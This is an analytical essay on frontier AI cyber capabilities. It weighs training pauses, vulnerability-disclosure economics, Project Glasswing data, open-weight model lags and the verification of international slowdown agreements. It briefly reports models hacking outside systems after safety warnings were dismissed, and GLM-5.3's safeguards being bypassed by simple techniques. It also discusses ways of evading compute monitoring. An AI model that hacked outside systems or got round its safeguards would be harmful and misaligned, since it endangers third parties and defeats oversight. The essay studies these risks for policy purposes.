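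The repair took four years. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete would double about ten times in that period. A badly drafted AI rule would therefore need to be corrected much more quickly.

But a frontier model is easier to control than an exploit. An exploit can be a page of code that one person writes and emails to another, whereas the developer of a closed model can cut off anyone who misuses it. Open-weight models are more like exploits, because anyone can copy them. The Wassenaar controls also applied to exports, so companies could go on developing the tools at home. That makes them a useful precedent for restricting access but a weak one for halting training.

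The history is also better evidence of the problems the controls caused than of what they achieved. Researchers' objections to the first draft were sound, but they don't show the amended controls were useless against companies selling spyware to dictators.

### Power in fewer hands

Brakes can also give a few companies and officials more power. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a handful of firms are allowed to build strong models, only their staff will have the access needed for much safety research. And if most applications rely on one model, a weakness in that model affects them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that nearly all ran Microsoft Windows. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian institute MP-IDSA, makes the related complaint that limited access to Mythos Preview creates an imbalance between those who have it and those who don't.

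This objection is strongest against access lists and licences. A pause on the largest training runs would instead stop the leaders from pulling further ahead while others caught up. It would still let officials decide who may resume, and Hodak's worry about surveillance would also apply.

### The cost of waiting

President Trump cites the size of the benefits and American dominance in AI as reasons to press ahead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September he promised not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" as they signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.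 This badly weakens the claim that companies can police themselves, though it doesn't refute the case for speed.

How much harm a delay would do depends on what else is slow. If a better model would find a drug that could go straight into clinical trials, a year's pause would make patients wait a year longer for it. The pause would matter much less if the trials already had more promising drugs than they could test. Kapoor and colleagues think that human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than the models' abilities do. They take this as a reason to speed up the trials, but it also implies that a pause in training would delay fewer benefits than AI companies suggest, and that Hendrycks's narrower pause would delay fewer still.

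The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose better AI is worth B a year, and a pause of T years reduces the probability of a catastrophe costing L by Δp. The pause is worthwhile if

Δp × L > B × T.

If the catastrophe would be as bad as losing 50 years of benefits, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it reduces the catastrophe's probability by more than 2 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound basis for estimating such probabilities, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. With disagreement that wide, some guesses could easily be above 2 points and others far below.

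This uncertainty counts against confidently continuing AI development as well as confidently pausing it. To choose between them, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to liberty, arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But developers who continue also impose a risk on patients whose hospital might have to close after a cyberattack, and those patients could reasonably reject the belief that the risk is small.

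## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Whether better models make that hospital safer depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. Security researchers argued about an older version of this question long before AI could find flaws. In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla asked, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, whether it does any good for defenders to look for flaws at all. A repair prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found the same flaw. If a program has so many flaws that two people rarely find the same one, repairing one achieves little, and publishing the repair shows attackers where to look.

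### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla compared two choices open to a researcher who has just found a flaw. Publishing it along with a patch leads to attacks on users who are slow to install the patch, at a cost C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too, which happens with probability p. The attacker then uses it in secret, at a cost C_priv, until someone notices and publishes it anyway. Publishing is therefore better only if

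p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If p is 10%, the secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones, while at 50% they would only have to do more damage.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked at whether programs were running out of flaws. If a program has few flaws and people keep repairing them, new reports should become rarer. He examined 1,391 flaws from a public database and found no clear decline in new reports. On the assumptions most favorable to flaw-hunting, half of a program's flaws would be found in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no decline. He suggested moving some of the effort from finding flaws to dealing with known ones, and noted that automatic patching would make publication more worthwhile by lowering C_pub.

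Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* used better data and reached a different answer. It traced when each flaw had entered OpenBSD's source code. People reported 58 of the oldest flaws in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study and only 28 in the second half, so OpenBSD was running out of old flaws, though slowly. Half of the old flaws reported had taken at least 2.6 years to come to light. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, and found that both had become less vulnerable.

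Mythos Preview found many flaws in these same two programs in 2026. The 27-year-old flaw it found in OpenBSD was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. A falling number of reports seems to mean that the current searchers are running out of flaws they can find. A better searcher can find ones they missed, so with each new generation of models, attackers and defenders may again compete to find flaws in code that seemed to have few left.

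Two studies in 2017 measured more directly how often different people find the same flaw. One of them, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), looked for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws. It found that two separate parties had reported 12.7% of them, with rates from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted repeat reports from the same person. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, is one example of a duplicate discovery. It went unnoticed for three years before Google and a Finnish firm found it within days of each other.

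The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, got a much lower figure from a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and their exploits. CyberScoop reported that other people had found 0.87% of the flaws in such a stockpile after 90 days, and about 5.7% after a year. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a presentation by one of the study's authors, warned that the results apply only to similar collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND measured how often secret flaws became public, not how often a hostile government finds them and keeps quiet.

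The Harvard team studied flaws that people had reported to software makers, many of which pay for reports, while RAND studied a collection of flaws that had stayed secret long enough for someone to build exploits for them. RAND's flaws were therefore probably harder to find. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody.

All of these figures also predate AI searchers, which probably find the same flaws more often than people do. Thor Lancelot Simon objected to Rescorla's argument on a mailing list in 2004, saying that in his experience other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Simon's objection is stronger now, because Carlini and colleagues had to send copies of Mythos Preview to different files to keep the copies from repeatedly finding the same bug. If attackers and defenders run similar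 models on the same code, p could be far above 12.7%. Defensive searching would then be worth more than Rescorla thought, but leaving a known flaw unrepaired would also be more dangerous.

### The value of a head start

In a simple model of what happens when both sides get faster, attackers and defenders search independently, and each side finds a given flaw at a constant rate. If the rates are a per year for attackers and d per year for defenders, attackers find the flaw first with probability a / (a + d). The rates below are invented for illustration.

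| Rates of finding a given flaw | Chance that attackers are first |
|---|---|
| Attackers 0.1 a year, defenders 0.2 | 33% |
| Both ten times faster | 33% |
| Both ten times faster, defenders three months earlier | 22% |
| Both ten times faster, defenders six months earlier | 15% |
| Both ten times faster, defenders a year earlier | 8% |

A head start changes the share of flaws each side finds first, whereas speeding up both sides equally does not. In the six-month case, defenders search at a rate of 2 a year while attackers are still at 0.1. After six months, defenders have found about 62% of the flaws first and attackers 3%. Attackers then get up to speed and find a third of the remaining 35% first, which brings their total to about 15%. This is the numerical case for restricted access, though the race to find flaws starts again with each stronger model.

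In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), a paper in the Journal of Strategic Studies, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their simple model of cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

The invented rates above produce the same pattern. A year after a program goes on sale, the chance that attackers have found a given flaw and defenders haven't is 7.8% at the original rates. If both sides search four times as fast, it rises to 14.8%, because attackers find many flaws they would otherwise have missed that year. At ten times the original rates it falls back to 8.6%, and at twenty times to 1.6%, because by then defenders have found nearly all the flaws. Attackers find a third of the flaws first at every speed, but when both sides search faster,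 attackers have less time to use each one before defenders find it too.

Nobody knows where today's software lies on that curve. An attacker also needs only one flaw, and in a program with 100 flaws, a 1.6% chance of holding each one gives attackers about an 80% chance of holding at least one. The model's least realistic assumption is that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as a defender finds it.

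### After the patch comes out

Once a patch is public, attackers can use it to work out what the flaw was. If users take 40 days to install a patch and attackers need 30 days to build an exploit from it, users are exposed for 10 days. If attackers need only one day, users are exposed for 39.

Thirty days is a reasonable figure for the years before AI. The RAND study found that developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit for a flaw they had already found, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). One day is also plausible, since Anthropic engineers with no security training had Mythos Preview find a flaw and build a complete exploit for it overnight. Neither figure is for work that starts from a patch, which may take more or less time.

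The effect of faster exploits depends on how quickly an organisation installs patches:

| Time to install a patch | Exposure if an exploit takes 30 days | Exposure if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days (a browser that updates itself) | none | 2 days |
| 30 days (a well-run company) | none | 29 days |
| 40 days | 10 days | 39 days |
| 2 years (a neglected industrial system) | 700 days | 729 days |

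Faster exploits add 29 days of exposure for every organisation here that takes 30 days or more to patch. The change is starkest for the well-run company, which used to finish patching before exploits appeared and is now exposed for almost a month each time. The industrial system was already exposed nearly all the time, so 29 more days make little difference, but it could still become much less safe because cheap exploits let more people attack it. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), RAND's summary, attributes the price of a zero-day exploit mostly to its value and scarcity rather than the labour of making it. If AI makes exploits plentiful, criminals who could never have afforded one may get them.

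### What happened at the Glasswing firms

Mosk has the best evidence so far of what defenders did with a head start. He counted the flaws that firms published in the six months before Project Glasswing's launch and the six months after. His 13 Glasswing firms are the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic's rules barred those firms from access throughout. If both groups' counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the difference in growth shows the effect of access.

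Before the launch, Glasswing firms each published about 29 flaws a month. Relative to the Chinese firms, their disclosures then rose by about 120%, or roughly 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, about doubled, which is useful evidence because Anthropic's own trials had looked mainly for memory errors. Mosk also ran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and, as expected, found no effect.

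The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Most of the Chinese firms are much smaller than the Glasswing firms, and they publish flaws under state rules, though Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure changed around the launch. When he compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle and Intel, he found an increase of about 40%, but the statistical evidence was weaker. That comparison covers only the first two months because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. When Mosk accounted for the Glasswing firms' use of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model released in February, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview relative to the Chinese firms fell to about 63%.

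The average Glasswing firm went from publishing about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff to publishing 32, as one would expect if the model was helping them. But reports from outside the firms also roughly tripled, mostly from people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024. The firms' own finds account for only about a third of the total rise, and some of the rest probably had other causes, such as outsiders using publicly available AI models.

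Mosk also measured how much established outside researchers shifted to other firms' software. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many as before in other non-Chinese firms' software. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. So the firms without Mythos Preview may have gained some scrutiny. But the numbers per person are small. For researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' software, the drop was about one flaw per person every two years, and part of it may reflect a decline that began before the launch.

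### Whether attackers lost anything

Mosk found that the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers were already using on the day of publication fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms, and by about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms. But the number of such flaws did not change, so the lower share does not show that attackers lost anything. If a group of firms publishes 400 flaws in a month and attackers are already using four of them, the share is 1%. If the group publishes 1,000 the next month and attackers are again using four, the share falls to 0.4%.

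Mosk says this himself, and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The result does show that attackers weren't using most of the extra flaws, but not that defenders left attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. He expects any such effect to take time, since most of the zero-days attackers used between April and September were probably developed before the launch.

The result is also mildly reassuring about Rescorla's worry that publishing more flaws would lead to more attacks. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

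The number of Glasswing flaws with a published demonstration exploit rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but known attacks did not increase. Mosk thinks attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. If so, attacks could increase once AI gives attackers more capacity.

The study measures how many flaws firms published and how fast they released patches. Its most important limit is that it does not measure whether users installed those patches. A firm could double both its published flaws and its patching speed without making its customers safer. Customers could even become less safe if they install patches slowly and attackers study the patches.

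### Flaws that nobody has repaired yet

Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outsiders' findings on to software makers, records how long each maker takes to fix a flaw. Glasswing firms took no longer than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Distributors of the Linux operating system still shipped half their fixes for Glasswing flaws within a day of publication.

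However, these measures cover only flaws that somebody had already repaired and published. Most of the 10,000 or more serious flaws that Anthropic's partners found in Glasswing's first weeks were still unpublished in May. The extra disclosures at Mosk's 13 firms come to about 470 a month. At that pace, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. The true wait is probably shorter, since the pace was rising and other organisations contributed to the 10,000, but firms were clearly finding flaws much faster than they were publishing them. According to Mosk, Epoch AI found a similar jump in published serious flaws at 21 large technology firms.

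VulnCheck's figures look much worse than Mosk's, with under 0.6% of Anthropic's reported findings marked as fixed by the autumn. Both can be right, because Mosk measured repair times only for completed repairs, while VulnCheck looked at everything Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's reports also went to many open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers, while the firms Mosk studied are among the richest in the world. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the record.

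A backlog of unrepaired flaws becomes more dangerous as attackers get faster at finding them. Suppose defenders have found a flaw but take six months to repair it. In the model above, attackers working at the old rate of 0.1 a year have about a 5% chance of finding that flaw before it is repaired. At the faster rate of 1 a year, the chance is 39%. If other developers soon have comparable models, as Anthropic expects, flaws that were fairly safe to leave for a few months could become urgent. Attackers would also have good reason to steal the lists of unrepaired flaws.

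### HAWK, a flaw caught before anyone relied on it

If defenders find a flaw before anyone uses the product, they face no backlog of fixes and no users who are slow to update. This happened in July 2026 with HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message or issued a software update. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

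Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Key strength is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack 2^64 times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

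Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to install anything. The designers lost years of work, but if the weakness had been found after banks and governments adopted the scheme, they would all have had to replace it. HAWK is a single case, and people are more likely to hear about searches that succeed. Still, software makers can likewise search new code before they release it. In the model above, six months of searching at the fast rate would remove about 63% of the flaws before the code had any users to attack. Searching before release does not help with the old code that most organisations run.

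### The attacks of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 several government authorities reported more successful attacks, whereas one might expect fewer if defenders were gaining overall. Bengio and colleagues had noted in February that evidence of attackers using AI was growing, but that evidence, unlike the autumn reports, came largely from AI companies' own analyses.

On 24 November the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

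Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. A single break-in at a shared supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

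Newsweek reported that the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. A warning is weaker evidence of a trend than a count of attacks. But three authorities in different countries described a rise at about the same time, so better reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Why repairs and attacks could rise together

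The most likely explanation is that the gains and losses went to different people, with better models making well-maintained systems safer and neglected ones more vulnerable. This is an inference that none of the studies or reports tests. Glasswing mainly helped large companies find new flaws in widely used products, many of which update automatically. The autumn attackers seem mostly to have used familiar methods against organisations with poor security. A company can fix hundreds of flaws in its browser while criminals break into a clinic through a server that nobody has patched since 2023.

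A less comfortable possible explanation is that by September attackers were building exploits from the unusually large number of flaws that Glasswing firms had published, too late for Mosk's study to detect. His evidence on attacks mostly concerns flaws published by August, and his comparison with large non-Chinese firms stops in May, while the NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September. This explanation also fits the NCSC's observations, since attacking an unpatched machine through a published flaw is not new and installing the patch would prevent it.

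Records of which flaws the autumn attackers used could show which of the two explanations is right. If most of the flaws were public before April 2026, or if the attackers mostly used stolen passwords, Glasswing's disclosures contributed little to the rise. If most became public after April, the head start helped the firms that had it but gave attackers new ways into organisations that patch slowly. The first explanation seems more likely for now, because Mosk found no early increase in attacks on the newly published flaws, but his numbers are small.

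On either explanation, many of the attackers used cheap models that were already available, so halting frontier training in the summer would have done little to stop them. A halt might have more effect on attacks in 2027, because open-weight models follow frontier models. Mosk cites AISI's finding that the best Chinese open models perform as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, the models criminals can run next summer depend partly on what the leading companies train this winter, and partly on whether developers of open models would keep improving them if the leading companies stopped.

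## Whether rivals would catch up, and whether a shared slowdown could be checked

If only the company with the best model stopped training, the next dangerous ability would be delayed just until the runner-up developed it. Among American companies, that delay could be very short, since GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month. If all the leading American companies stopped together, the main rivals would be Chinese developers, whose strongest models are mostly open-weight. Several groups have measured how far those models trail American ones in hacking.

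### How far behind the open models are

Testers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that scored about the same as a new open one and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this in July 2026 with 70 tasks that each test one skill. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

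CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's, but its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. The gap was wider on a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, where they scored 42% and 61%. Public problems can end up in a model's training data, so lags measured on public tests may be underestimates.

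The next strong Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came out in July. A joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that it completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview first did so. Kimi K3 had nearly caught up by that measure, but it averaged only 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also failed to run code of its choice through any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best models did so for about 20.

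In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got round the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In June Anthropic had expected many developers to have comparable models in 6 to 12 months, so the first one without effective safeguards arrived about three months before the six-month mark.

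Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others also found GLM-5.3 capable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which it built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each by working backwards from patches that had not yet reached users. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, although that was Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

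The newest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI compared it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to approved users in June, on three new simulated networks. According to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over in every run. The differences are too small to show that the Chinese model is better, but they suggest that the two are close.

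| Open-weight model | Tester | Comparable closed model or level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, single-skill tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, single-skill tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber index | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |
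| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, new networks | Mythos 5 | 4 months (5 to the open weights) |

The true lag could be somewhat longer, since release dates don't capture the time companies spend using their best models internally. It could also be somewhat shorter, since AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

Price also matters to attackers. A full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 attempts with V4-Pro cost as much as one with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but someone trying to break into any one of a thousand badly defended companies may still prefer it.

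AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest they can. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, an open model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, would arrive between January and April 2027. Britain's NCSC also expects open models to match today's closed frontier models in 2027.

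### What keeps rivals behind, and what helps them

The clearest American advantage is computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If each country put the same share of its chips into one training run, a run that took the United States one month would take China about seven months. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

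The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which helps preserve its advantage in computing power. Chinese models' lag in hacking still narrowed between 2025 and the middle of 2026, though it might have narrowed faster without the restrictions. Computing power may matter more as AI takes over research, because a developer with more chips can run more automated researchers.

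Copying shortens the lag. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers to a large number of questions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. The committee is not a neutral judge of a rival country, but American officials have made similar accusations about particular models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026).

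The Decoder suggests distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on the early stages of an exploit and failed at the last one. A student model might learn the steps it sees most often without learning how to complete the exploit. If so, the limit didn't last long, because GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits within weeks.

The effect of an American stop depends heavily on how much Chinese developers rely on copying. If they learn mostly from American models, they would slow down too once there were no new ones to copy, and the stop could delay the next ability by much more than seven months. If they could continue alone, the stop would gain only the measured lag. Mythos Preview provides some evidence, though not conclusive, that they could. Anthropic never put it on general sale, which made it harder to copy, yet an open model from Z.ai had a similar ability within five months. But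 Z.ai could have learned from other American models that were on sale.

Someone who stole a model's weights would not lag behind its developer on that model. A 2024 RAND Corporation report listed 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. Theft is a particular problem for a company that stops training, because the thief can continue from where the company stopped.

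Published methods help rivals more slowly, because the rivals still have to do the training. Knowing that a method works is also useful to a competitor, even when the details are secret. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that models improved greatly when they reasoned at length before answering, but it kept the method private. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and published both its method and its weights.

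### The race as a game

Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would support slowing down if others did. Their position resembles a standard problem in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to slow down or race, and that these numbers measure how good each outcome is for them:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
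| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China slows, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed.

Inspections can change this. Suppose both promise to slow down, and that if either catches the other cheating it starts racing again, which leaves them with 1 each. If *q* is the chance of catching a cheat, cheating on an honest partner is worth

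4 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 4 − 3*q*.

Keeping the promise is worth 3 and cheating is worth 4 − 3*q* on average, where *q* is the chance of being caught. Slowing is better when *q* is more than one in three, so inspectors wouldn't need to catch every cheat.

The one-in-three result depends on several assumptions, most of them optimistic. One is that the other side will keep its promise. If there is only an even chance of that, and either side can catch the other cheating, the chance of detection has to be above one in two. If the chance that the other side keeps its promise is one in four, the chance of detection has to be above two in three. When neither side expects the other to slow down, racing is still the best choice for both, so inspections make a deal possible but don't guarantee one.

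It also assumes that a country caught cheating has gained nothing. A country that had secretly trained a better model would keep it, so being caught might leave it with 2 instead of 1. The chance of detection would then have to be greater than one in two. If being caught left it with 3, even certain detection would not deter it. Inspectors therefore have to find a secret training run before it ends, and a large run can take as little as a month.

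False alarms also make a deal harder. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest country one time in ten and both sides then resumed racing, the required detection rate would rise to 40%.

The numbers in the table are invented, and much of the debate about slowing down is about what they should be. Somebody who expects the winner to dominate the world might value racing alone at 10, in which case the chance of detection must be higher than about 78%. Researchers at MIRI think the winner would lose control of what it built. If racing alone is worth only 2, each country does better by slowing whenever it expects the other to slow, even without inspectors. Each would then have to convince the other that it shared this view of the danger.

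The two countries also differ more than the table shows. If each hid 1% of its computing power, the secret American project would be about seven times as large as the Chinese one. China might therefore reasonably demand stricter inspections, and the United States might refuse them because it has more to hide from a competitor.

### What inspectors could see

Unverified promises have failed before. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no provision for inspectors, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. AI training is in one respect easier to monitor than biological weapons work, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips.

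Governments could start by recording who buys those chips. A register would miss smuggled chips and any that a country made for itself outside the system. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. About 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations, PauseAI's limit, in a month, so even the lowest estimate is enough for one such run.

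Satellites and electricity records could help find undeclared data centres. They show that a building uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, but not what its computers are doing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of automated researchers. A country could also hide AI chips in an ordinary data centre.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they hold. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare their records with the training the developer had declared. If a secret run used 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, checking 41 chips at random would give inspectors slightly more than a one-in-three chance of finding one that took part. Checking 300 would raise the chance to 95%. Because so few checks are needed, the method looks practical for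 declared data centres if nobody can tamper with the records. It would not find the 1,000 chips if they were in a secret building, because inspectors would check only declared chips.

Inspectors inside a company, such as Amodei's embedded evaluators, can ask staff what they are working on and notice when the answers don't match the records. They can't inspect a project they don't know exists, although a whistleblower might tell them about it. Rival countries would also suspect each other's inspectors of spying. A Chinese inspector who understood Anthropic's training well enough to check it could take home knowledge that helped China catch up.

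All these methods work best against large training runs. They would do little about cheaper improvements, such as connecting an existing model to better tools, which anyone can now do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Inspections could therefore do much more to support a slowdown at the frontier than to stop the spread of abilities that open models already have.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has specified what countries would sign in more detail than most advocates of a halt. Its draft agreement of November 2025 proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using today's AI applications.

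The drafters set these limits so low to leave little room for cheating. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, a cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A cheat might connect 100 such clusters, each small enough to escape registration. If they worked together perfectly, their 1,600 chips would finish in about 18 days. Slow connections between buildings would hold them back, but even at a tenth of the speed they would finish in six months. The agreement would forbid this, but counting large data centres would not reveal it.

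The draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, including work on more efficient training. This ban is the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher may need only a notebook and a small computer. MIRI proposes relying on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. These methods could deter a large research group but would probably miss a careful small one.

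MIRI's researchers believe the agreement would prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today. They concede that technical progress could weaken it and that countries lack the political will to adopt it. The low limits strengthen Hodak's warning about surveillance, since even a company with three eight-chip servers would have to declare them.

### What China already requires

China regulates AI services in more detail than the United States does at the federal level, but its rules mostly apply when a service reaches the public. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The assessment covers political values, discrimination and reliability.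 It would not stop a company from training a more capable model or using one internally.

Chinese leaders have also started to treat AI as a possible source of disasters. A national emergency plan released in February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. In September, a government-backed standards committee issued guidelines that sort AI incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks, into ten types and four levels of severity. The committee's nonbinding general safety framework lists loss of human control as a risk.

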